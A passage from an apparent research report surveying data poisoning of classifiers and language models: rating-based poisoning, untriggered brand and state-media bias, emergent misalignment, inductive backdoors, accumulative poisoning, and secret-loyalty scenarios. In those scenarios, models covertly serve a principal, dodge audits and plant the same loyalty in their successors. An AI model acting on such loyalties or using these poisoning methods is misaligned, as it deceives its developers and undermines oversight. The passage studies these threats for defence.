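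The formula for mixed data assumes that the clean points are independent of one another and that their average stays fixed. If normal traffic is drifting towards the attack, clean data helps the attacker. The formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting clean points as its centre moves, which Kloft and Laskov call an artificial assumption. In their model, every clean point lies within *r* of the original centre, so a detector whose centre has moved more than 2*r* would reject them all, leaving nothing to pull the centre back. The 75% in the last row is therefore unreliable, and a smaller share might be enough once the detector begins to reject much of the clean data.

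Kloft and Laskov fixed this by adding an alarm limit. If the detector rejects more than a fraction α of clean points, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe version. The expected shift then stays below

*r* [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With 5% poison and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058*r*, compared with 0.053*r* in the simpler formula. The theory predicted that one of the web attacks would need 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation, the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

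The alarm limit only works if the operator can tell how many of the rejected points are clean. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and training on it only once there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate.

### When to poison a stream

The centroid detector learns only what is normal. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied classifiers that learn to separate two categories and update after every example. If *w* stands for the classifier's parameters, each update is roughly

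*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − ηₜ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the newest example and ηₜ is the learning rate at that step. The centroid update has the same form. A constant learning rate of 1/*n* gives the detector with a fixed memory, and a rate that falls as data accumulates gives the one that keeps everything.

In Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, the attacker tried to make a classifier less accurate by changing a limited number of examples in a stream of 400. The tasks included telling handwritten 1s from 7s and recognising spam. Attacks that placed poisoned examples at chosen positions in the stream worked better than reversing labels, and better than an attack designed for ordinary training, whose poisoned examples went in at random positions.

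The best positions for poisoned examples in the stream depended on the learning rate and the attacker's goal. If only the final classifier mattered and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the attacks mostly changed examples near the end, leaving little clean data to correct the damage. If the rate fell quickly, they changed examples at the start, because the first few had the largest effect and later ones could barely undo it. When the attacker wanted the classifier to perform badly throughout, poisoning early or across the whole stream worked better.

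Classifiers with a quickly falling learning rate were the most vulnerable. In the centroid result, by contrast, keeping all the data made the detector harder to move. Kloft and Laskov's detector starts with *n* clean points, so the attacker arrives after the most influential part of training. A falling learning rate protects a model against attackers who arrive late, but it makes early poisoning very hard to correct.

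Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging many recent classifiers so that a few examples have less influence, but they didn't test this. Their attacker was much stronger than a real one would be because it knew the entire stream in advance. The poison also only had to stay within a fixed range of values, whether or not the current classifier would accept it. Their results therefore show how much timing matters, but not that an attacker could move the classifier through a series of individually acceptable steps.

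### Poisoning through user ratings

As the first section described, users might coax an assistant into slanted answers and then give those answers a thumbs up. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested one round of such an attack.

The attacker in the study is an ordinary user who can choose a prompt and rate the model's answer but cannot write it. The attacker has nothing to reward if the model never gives the wanted answer, and rewarding an answer it always gives teaches it very little. The attacker therefore asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up only when it picks the false one. Including in the prompt the question the attacker wants to influence helps the model carry the preference over to that question.

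Hillel and colleagues simulated this with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them from the attacker, using KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad ratings. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. Given two statements about the animal, the original model chose the false one 5% of the time. After training on the poisoned ratings, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had included the target question. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

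After poisoning with false financial news, the model chose the attacker's version 80.7% of the time. A model trained without poison already did so 34% of the time, so the attack had less room to raise the rate. Even with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the poisoned model chose the attacker's version 73% of the time.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, which is how people normally use an assistant. For the invented animal and the financial news, the model went back to its original answers in tests with up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. It gave the false answer 16% of the time in a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, but few developers would train on ratings if half of them came from an attacker.

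Insecure code was an exception. The attacker rewarded code that skipped a standard security check when connecting to a website. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code with this flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already does is easier than making it accept a new fact that contradicts what it knows. Ratings could therefore be better suited to shifting habits and preferences than to planting false beliefs.

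The training method also mattered. With DPO instead of KTO, the model chose the false statement about 11% of the time and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but both figures are far below KTO's 51% and 65%. They did not filter the ratings, as a company might, and they tested only a few target claims.

### What carries over to language models

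*LLM Hypnosis* produced what this report calls standing shifts in a single round of training. A drift attack would repeat the process, with the attacker rating the answers of each newly updated model. None of the experiments described above tested this on a language model, so it is unclear how much of the older theory applies.

Each step is limited in a similar way when a model learns from ratings. The model learns only from answers it actually gives, much as a centroid detector learns only from points within *r* of its centre. If one update makes slightly slanted answers more common, the attacker may be able to elicit and reward a more slanted answer next time. The combined attack on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the previous section offers some support for this, but it involved only one transition between two training stages, and the attacker poisoned the data directly rather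 than through ratings.

The ceiling of *r*ν/(1 − ν) is harder to transfer because it depends on every clean point pulling the centroid back. In the ratings experiment, however, 10,000 clean examples did little to weaken 100 poisoned ones. Hillel and colleagues think this is because most clean ratings are unrelated to the attacker's claim and so don't oppose it.

If they are right, the relevant share is the attacker's share of ratings on the same subject, not of all ratings. For an invented animal, that share would be close to 100%, so the formula would set no useful limit. For something that affects most conversations, such as how readily the model flatters people, thousands of other users would be rating the same behaviour. Their ratings could counteract the attacker's, but only if they disagreed with the attacker. If most users also enjoy flattery, they would push the model in the same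 direction.

Other evidence suggests that the overall share of poisoned data can matter too. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack in which 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. It concludes that success depended on the percentage of poison, not the number of poisoned examples. This comparison alone doesn't prove that conclusion, because 2,000 might already be enough for the attack to reach full strength. Still, it is a reason not to assume that clean data never dilutes a shift in a language model.

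The effect of memory depends on how a developer builds each new version. Continuing to train the previous version resembles the detector with a fixed memory, because new data gradually replaces the influence of the old. Starting again from a clean base model may not remove the drift, since the attack on the network detector worked even though the operator retrained it from scratch every week. The same could happen to an assistant if the new version learns from conversations with the old one, or if the old one helps choose the training data. Starting again would be safer if the developer used only data collected before the attack, but the new version would then miss whatever users had legitimately taught the old one since.

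A user who rates answers also knows less than Kloft and Laskov's attacker, who can always see exactly where the centre is. The user can check whether each new version's answers have changed, but can't see the other ratings or the developer's filters. There is no known equivalent of *r* for a language model, and slanted answers can differ from neutral ones in many ways at once. Without such a measure, nobody can calculate how many rounds an attack would take or be sure that the drift would level off.

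## Can poisoned text make a language model lean without any trigger?

Besides manipulating user ratings, an attacker can shift a language model's ordinary answers by repeating a claim throughout the training text. The model then becomes more likely to make that claim to anyone who asks. This doesn't require a trigger, an account with the developer or a series of updates. But the training data usually also contains honest text on the same subject, which can weaken the effect. A rare trigger avoids this problem because honest text seldom contains it.

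### What the poison competes with

A model predicts its training text best by copying the frequencies in it. Suppose a question comes up many times in the training text, and a fraction *q* of the answers make the attacker's claim. If the model gives that claim a probability *p*, its average loss on the question is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* = *q*, so with *m* poisoned answers and *k* clean ones, the model should give the claim a probability of about *m*/(*m* + *k*).

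No clean documents contain a nonsense trigger, so *k* is zero. If 250 documents pair the trigger with the payload, the model learns about the trigger only from them, however much other text it is trained on. But if 250 poisoned documents say that one car maker is better than another, and 10,000 clean documents say the opposite, the attacker's share is 2.4%. It falls to about 0.25% if the developer collects ten times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned documents, but this doesn't mean that 250 documents could change a model's answers on a popular subject.

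Clean text gets little extra help from being true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59.0%. When one consistent false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The truth did slightly better than a false rule of a different design, so a consistent error doesn't always match or beat the truth. Still, a coordinated campaign that repeats one falsehood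 resembles the consistent rule more than the random mistakes.

It is harder to mislead a model with poisoned text on a question it already answers correctly. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining four models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-established facts. They varied the share of texts that gave a false version of the fact.

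| Share of texts with the false version | Models gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% of the time |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and up to about 64% |

About a quarter to a third of answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Among the rest, the share of false answers roughly followed the share of false statements in the text, as the formula predicts. Answers about concrete, widely known facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones. This fits the formula less well, because the original pretraining data presumably contained more true statements about the widely known facts.

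If a false claim competes mainly with text on the same subject, clean text about other subjects should do little to remove it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They taught models false capitals for a set of countries, then continued training on text that did not mention those countries. After 2,048 updates on this text, the models began their answer with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on true statements about the same countries suppressed the false answers.

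### Brand preferences before and after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues, who developed the HalfLife estimate, also tested how planted comments affect a model. Their poison favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 40 short exchanges that praised the chosen company and mixed them into pretraining data at three poison rates. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety examples.

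To measure the preference, they took 20 new statements for each pair and made a second version of each with the company names swapped. The score is how often the model gave the higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's choice. Models trained without poison scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, compared with a clean model of the same size.

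| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

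At the lowest poison rate, the larger pretrained models shifted more, but they also trained on more data and therefore more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison each, they shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Before fine-tuning, the amount of poison seems to have mattered more than the rate, as it does for backdoors.

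Simple competition between poisoned and clean text doesn't easily explain that, since the larger model was also trained on about ten times as much clean text. Perhaps very little of that text competed directly with the poison. Many web pages discuss Citroën and Renault, but few say outright which is better on rough rural roads. The larger model may also have learned more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

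At the highest poisoning rate, the largest model must have seen each of the 40 poisoned exchanges roughly 20,000 times, so the experiment doesn't show what a smaller and more varied set of comments would do.

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the preference. In the largest model at 0.1% poison, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. After fine-tuning, using a hundred times more poison made no consistent difference. Each pair had only 20 test statements, so gaps of two or three points could be chance.

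Graf and colleagues also tried poisoned text without speaker labels, which would be harder to filter out. At the highest poisoning rate, it shifted the pretrained models about as much as the labelled version. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 9.0 points of that shift and the largest kept none. In the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues, by contrast, prose worked much better than sample conversations.

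### Why the preference faded more in larger models

At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Graf and colleagues report this trend but don't explain it.

One possibility is that larger models learn more from the fine-tuning data. If the data teaches an assistant to give balanced answers, a model that generalises better might also give them about car makers the data never mentions. The learning rate could also be responsible. Graf and colleagues used the same rate at every size, but developers usually choose lower rates for larger models because a given rate can disrupt them more.

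The preference might also remain but no longer show up in the test. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the format of its poison and each fine-tuned model in its chat format. A larger model may be better at separating what web comments say from what an assistant says. Testing the fine-tuned models in the format of the poison would help distinguish this explanation from real forgetting.

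Zhang and colleagues planted an untriggered bias that survived clean post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a larger model doesn't necessarily lose the bias. This pattern may not continue in much larger models.

### State media in the training data

The best evidence of a lean in commercial models comes from studies of text that governments wrote for people to read. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six such studies. Five concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripted articles to print.

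The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with scripted articles or articles from a state-approved news app, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3.3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

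Commercial companies don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for signs that their models had memorised state media. Given the first ten words of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state media, the models completed it almost exactly in 3% to nearly 10% of cases. They completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often.

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested cause and effect by continuing the pretraining of the open model Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general web text. They then taught each version to answer questions using the same English examples. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model in almost 80% of comparisons. The other state-controlled news had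 a smaller effect, and the general web text had the smallest. The shift also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

The 80% figure measures how consistently the answers shifted, not how far, but some shifts were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

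Llama 2 was also easy to influence because it had been trained on very little other Chinese text, and because the articles came at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely this setup resembles commercial training, though they got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1.

The fourth study compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language to hide which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked.

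When a language model judged the answers, larger models showed a bigger gap between the languages. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 88.2% of cases for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. However, Claude Opus judged both models' answers, including its own, and GPT-4o judged its own answers and GPT-3.5's. The brand experiment found the opposite trend with size after fine-tuning, but the two results aren't directly comparable. State wording makes up a large share of Chinese text about politics, and English-language post-training may do little to counter it.

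The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government and institutions more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and people in different countries may write differently about their governments for other reasons. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive and base their argument on all six together.

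The original tests used models from 2023 to 2025. Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies with newer models and reported on a companion website that the main results held. Every newer model they tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed state-media phrases much more often than the older ones.

### Influence without an attack on a model

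State media published these articles to persuade human readers. The articles reach training sets partly because state media rarely charge for access, while many independent publishers put their work behind paywalls or sue AI companies that use it. Waight and colleagues think the influence on models so far has been indirect and unintentional. They compare it to data poisoning but note that this kind of influence doesn't require intent.

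Under this report's definition, text is data poisoning only if someone publishes or alters it in order to change a model. The Pravda network, covered in a later section, is a more likely example. The distinction matters less to users, who get the same slanted answer either way, than to anyone assigning blame or estimating how much worse the slant could get. A government that set out to influence models could choose its wording, languages and websites for that purpose.

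A developer can remove planted comments without losing much useful text, but removing all state-influenced text would take out much of what is written in some languages about their countries' politics. The developer would also have to decide what counts as state-influenced. Filtering cannot restore the critical text that censorship removes, which would otherwise compete with the state-influenced text.

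### False claims that standard tests miss

Poisoned text can bias a model without lowering its scores on standard tests. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used training dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to produce harmful medical errors, but they still matched clean models on the open benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models.

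In one experiment, a million of the 100 billion training tokens were vaccine misinformation. A language model wrote the 2,000 fake articles for about $5. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. It is less surprising that so little poison had an effect given the competition described above, because a million tokens could be a sizeable part of the text about vaccines.

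The benchmarks probably missed the damage because few of their questions concerned the poisoned claims. Alber and colleagues checked the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though the reported figures imply about one warning in five was a false alarm. The method can only check claims the database covers, so it wouldn't help detect a preference between two car makers.

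Asking about the false claim directly isn't always enough either. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on data that included Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts falsely said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The posts made up less than 2% of the training tokens.

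The researchers then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Models trained on the posts reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 answers included the number 183, so a search for it would have missed the other 8. In a further test, passages that combined the correct number, 24, with the false wording about arrests still produced the false story in 58.3% of answers.

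Direct questions can also overstate how much a false claim will affect a model's other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu taught eight models false capitals, then had them answer yes-or-no questions in a guessing game. A fixed rule used the answers to pick a capital from eight cities. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital over the true one at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of models trained on true statements.

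### Narrow bad examples and broad bad behaviour

In the examples so far, the poisoned text was about the same subject as the shift it caused. In *emergent misalignment*, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). They fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations that weren't about code.

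Two comparisons helped to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code showed no such change, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes didn't change either. In those examples the assistant wasn't harming an unsuspecting user, as it was in the original training data.

One explanation is that the model learns something general about what kind of assistant it is. It could fit the examples by learning a special rule for code, or by becoming more like a character who harms people, and the second change would affect its answers on every subject. Researchers later found internal features resembling a "misaligned persona" whose activity predicts and controls the behaviour. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the cause of the broad effect is still contested. It also notes that the problems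 vary with the training data. Insecure code tends to lead to control-seeking and privacy violations, while incorrect advice leads to directly harmful recommendations.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

An attacker might use this to get around the competition from clean text, since poison that changed a model's general character could affect thousands of subjects without outweighing the clean text on each. But the attacker would need influence over fine-tuning, and in the original experiments the narrow bad examples were the fine-tuning task itself, not a trace amount hidden in clean data. A model that misbehaves in 40% of its answers is also easy to notice, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026)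 cites research showing several quick ways to realign such a model.

### Do the shifts add up over successive versions?

These experiments show that a false claim can last through further training on other subjects, and that more exposure to it within one training run strengthens its effect. None of them poisoned a series of released models with clean post-training after each round, so the idea that small shifts add up from one version to the next is an inference from these results.

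Much depends on which model the developer builds on. Suppose each new version continues from the last finished assistant, each round of poisoned text adds a shift *s*, and clean post-training leaves a fraction *u* of the total. After many rounds, the shift in the finished assistant would level off at

*us*/(1 − *u*)

In the brand experiment at 0.1% poison, *s* was 19.0 points for the largest model and *u* was about 0.14, which gives a limit of about 3 points. One round left 2.6 points, so an attacker would gain almost nothing from further rounds. For the smallest model, the limit is about 12 points, compared with 7.4 after one round. These limits are only illustrative, because nobody has tested whether *s* and *u* stay the same from round to round.

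A developer might instead continue from the pretrained model and repeat the post-training for each release. The pretrained model's shift would then remain in full and could grow. Further poisoning may have less effect, though, since raising the poison rate from 0.01% to 0.1% moved the largest pretrained model by only another 0.3 points.

If the developer trains every version from scratch, the same poisoned web pages can slant each one without the slant growing from version to version. This could explain the state-media results. The newer models memorised more state-media phrases than the older ones, but they also differ in size, data and training methods, so the increase doesn't show that the lean carried over from one version to the next. None of these studies tested the route described earlier, in which a new version is trained on the old one's answers.

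A steady supply of poisoned data might not make a model drift steadily. Churina and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training and found that preferences for true answers often stayed stable for a long time and then flipped quickly. When the data contained only false versions, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. If the same thing happened across releases, a developer could find no change over several releases and then a sudden jump in the next.

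## Can an attack combine slow build-up with a sudden outcome?

An attacker could try to design data that produces a sudden jump, although Churina and colleagues did not. Many small updates would prepare the model while its behaviour looked normal, and a single event would then cause the damage.

Researchers have built an attack on image classifiers that combines slow build-up with a sudden outcome. In language models, researchers have found triggers that a model infers for itself, and traits that pass from one model to another through unrelated data. In the most serious version, a model would secretly serve someone and make its successors do the same. So far, this has been forecast but not shown in an experiment.

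### A quiet phase before the collapse

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, attacked classifiers that keep learning from a stream of new pictures. In *accumulative poisoning*, the attacker first uses many updates to make the model sensitive to one later batch of examples, while keeping its accuracy nearly unchanged. When the model trains on that batch, its accuracy drops in a single step. An ordinary attack on a stream lowers accuracy a little with each batch, so an operator who monitors accuracy can see the decline and stop the updates.

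Let *v* be the gradient of the loss on ordinary test pictures and *b* the gradient of the loss on the final batch. Training on the final batch changes the ordinary loss by approximately

−η(*v* · *b*)

where η is the learning rate. Zhan and colleagues used the same approximation to explain how clean training erodes a backdoor. Normally *v* · *b* is positive, because what a model learns from one batch of pictures also helps with others, and so the loss falls. The attacker uses the quiet phase to make *v* · *b* as negative as possible, so that the final batch raises the loss instead. Until then, the ordinary loss may rise by no more than a small tolerance γ.

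To achieve both aims, the attacker slightly alters the pictures in each quiet batch. Training on the altered pictures has nearly the same effect as training on the originals, but also lowers *v* · *b* a little.

An accuracy monitor misses this build-up because it measures the model's current performance, while *v* · *b* describes the effect of an update that hasn't happened yet. The model can move steadily closer to collapse without any drop in accuracy. A boiling-frog attack gives more warning because the detector misses more attacks every week.

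Pang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, until it classified 83.38% of test pictures correctly. After 1,000 updates of gradual poisoning, its accuracy was still 82.09%. One update on a batch of clean pictures then reduced accuracy to 27.66%. Without the gradual poisoning, even a poisoned batch reduced accuracy only to 72.07%.

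These figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker alters model updates rather than pictures. An attacker who could alter only the pictures did much less damage, with a final drop in accuracy of about 3 to 12 points. In one of the strongest versions, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 70.1%. A similar poisoned batch without the quiet phase lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The preparation therefore made the damage about four times as large, but it didn't ruin the classifier.

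The attacker also knew the model's exact parameters throughout, and in most of these tests altered every picture in the quiet phase. When the attacker altered only a tenth of them, the final drop was 2 to 6 points, depending on the method.

The slow build-up isn't always hard to notice. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack on three datasets in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.7% before the final batch, a ten-point loss that an operator would probably notice. The final batch then reduced it to 50.4%. They also cut this final drop to about 4 points with a defence that compares the current model's outputs with those of an older copy.

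Pang and colleagues call the final batch a "trigger batch". Unlike a backdoor's trigger, it is training data, so the attacker never has to influence what users type or show to the finished model. The attacker prepares the model over many updates, then causes a lasting, general loss of accuracy with a single update. This suits systems that update while people are using them. If a language model lost accuracy this way during training, its developer would probably notice before releasing it.

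*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes the reverse combination, a backdoor whose payload gets worse in stages as the input contains more triggers.

### Triggers that the training data never mention

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues, who had reported emergent misalignment earlier that year, described *inductive backdoors*. In these backdoors, the model uses its existing knowledge to infer a trigger or payload that does not appear in the training data.

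In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first film, which is set in that year. The fine-tuning data never described those goals. The model apparently used information about the films from pretraining to link 1984 to that version of the character.

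In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about a person's life and tastes. All of them fitted Adolf Hitler, but each was harmless and none identified him on its own. The model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. They also tied the persona to a cue, so that the model adopted it only when asked for a particular format.

Pretraining is the slow part of this process, and it gives the model its knowledge of films and historical figures without an attacker's help. A small fine-tuning dataset then determines how the model uses that knowledge. A developer who searched this dataset for the harmful behaviour would not find it. However, the attacker can only rely on associations the model already has, and can't be sure which ones it will use.

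A trigger can also emerge when a developer tries to make a model safer. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on the kind of narrow bad examples that cause emergent misalignment. Mixing in benign data, or training on it afterwards, could leave misbehaviour that appeared only when a prompt resembled the bad examples. One model trained on insecure code and then on benign data misbehaved again when asked to answer in the form of a Python string.

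In such a case, a standing shift has turned into something like a backdoor, although nobody chose the trigger. The same might happen to a model that has drifted. Clean training could restore its ordinary answers but leave part of the shift, which would then appear only in response to a cue that the developer didn't think to test.

### Could poisoned pretraining prepare a later attack?

Inductive backdoors draw on what a model happened to learn in pretraining. An attacker might also try to add knowledge at that stage for later use. Poisoned web text could describe a person or group, their goals, and how a devoted agent would act for them. Training on this text would not make the model loyal, but it might reduce the number of poisoned examples needed later in post-training, because those examples would only have to connect the model's behaviour to something it had already learned.

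Preparatory text might reduce the amount of poisoned post-training data an attack needs, but this is a hypothesis. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists such preparation among the attack routes that researchers still need to test for feasibility. A direct test would compare two models, only one of which had seen the preparatory text, and measure how much poisoned post-training data each needed for the attack to work.

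Earlier results offer some indirect support. Hu and colleagues used prose to plant a backdoor in an agent, which suggests that what a model reads can affect what it later does. Sanderson and colleagues showed that poison at one stage can reduce the amount needed at the next, though both stages were part of post-training.

Other evidence suggests that the preparation could fade or add little. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining mostly faded. Large models have also already learned a lot about major governments, companies and public figures, so preparatory text would matter more for an obscure group or an invented character.

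### Loyalties with and without a password

A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves a particular actor, called the *principal*, such as a government, a company or an executive. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, these loyalties vary in how broad a range of conditions activates them and in how freely the model chooses its actions. A basic backdoor is narrow in both respects because the attacker fixes the trigger and the payload in advance. A model with the broadest loyalty would look for opportunities in every interaction and work out for itself what would help the principal.

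Davidson, who wrote the Forethought research note discussed earlier, distinguishes loyalties that need a password from those that don't.

| | With a password | Without a password |
|---|---|---|
| **When the model serves the principal** | After it reads the password | All the time |
| **What someone must do after training** | Get the password to copies of the model in use | Nothing |
| **Closest form of poisoning** | A triggered attack with an open-ended payload | A standing shift that shows only when there is something to gain |

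Suppose a company has handed almost all of its AI research over to AI systems. A model with a loyalty that needs no password would interfere with the development of the next model to give it the same loyalty. That model would do the same to its successor. Eventually, every advanced system from the company would serve the principal, and together they might seize power on the principal's behalf.

If the attack used a password, an insider would first have to put it where copies of the model would read it while working. Those copies would pass it on to others until most copies were serving the principal, and they would then interfere with the next model in the same way.

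Davidson also considers a password that only removes a model's safety restrictions, so that the model follows whatever instructions come next. An insider could use the password to get help planting a loyalty in a later model. Davidson finds such a password much less worrying than a full loyalty, but possibly much harder to prevent.

These scenarios also combine slow build-up with a sudden outcome, but unlike in accumulative poisoning, the build-up happens over generations of models. The attacker may have to supply poison only once, because each model then prepares the next, whereas an attacker who relies on drift has to supply it repeatedly.

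### What the scenario assumes

Davidson believes such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, lists three conditions that would all have to hold. Training must produce the loyalty the principal intended, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must have enough ability and access to advance the principal's goals.

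Automated AI research would meet the last condition, and the post predicts that it will arrive before two alternatives, superhuman persuasion and control over physical systems. The post also argues that an attacker would probably wait for automated research anyway, because instilling a loyalty may be too difficult for one person without substantial help from AI.

So far, researchers have built only narrow loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only with certain users. At every size, the models did so in about 70% of conversations with those users.

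The loyalty was much harder to teach than an ordinary backdoor. A backdoor with a fixed trigger reached a success rate of about 100% within 1,000 examples. In a later set of runs, the models were trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times and showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the relevant conversations. This percentage did not fall steadily as the poisoned share of the data dropped from 12.5% to 3.1%, which fits the earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

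Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected its loyalty unless they already knew whom it was loyal to, whereas checks of the training data did find poisoned examples. These loyalties still had a fairly specific condition and kind of action. It is not yet known whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when and how to serve someone.

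A model can also favour someone without any attack. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and said it had emerged from what the model knew about its own origins.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A loyal model could influence its successor by writing visibly poisoned training examples, but it might also do so without leaving any visible sign in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated text written by another model with that trait. They called this *subliminal learning*.

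Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard subliminal learning experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves, for example, cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing something other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of the rest. The student is then more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

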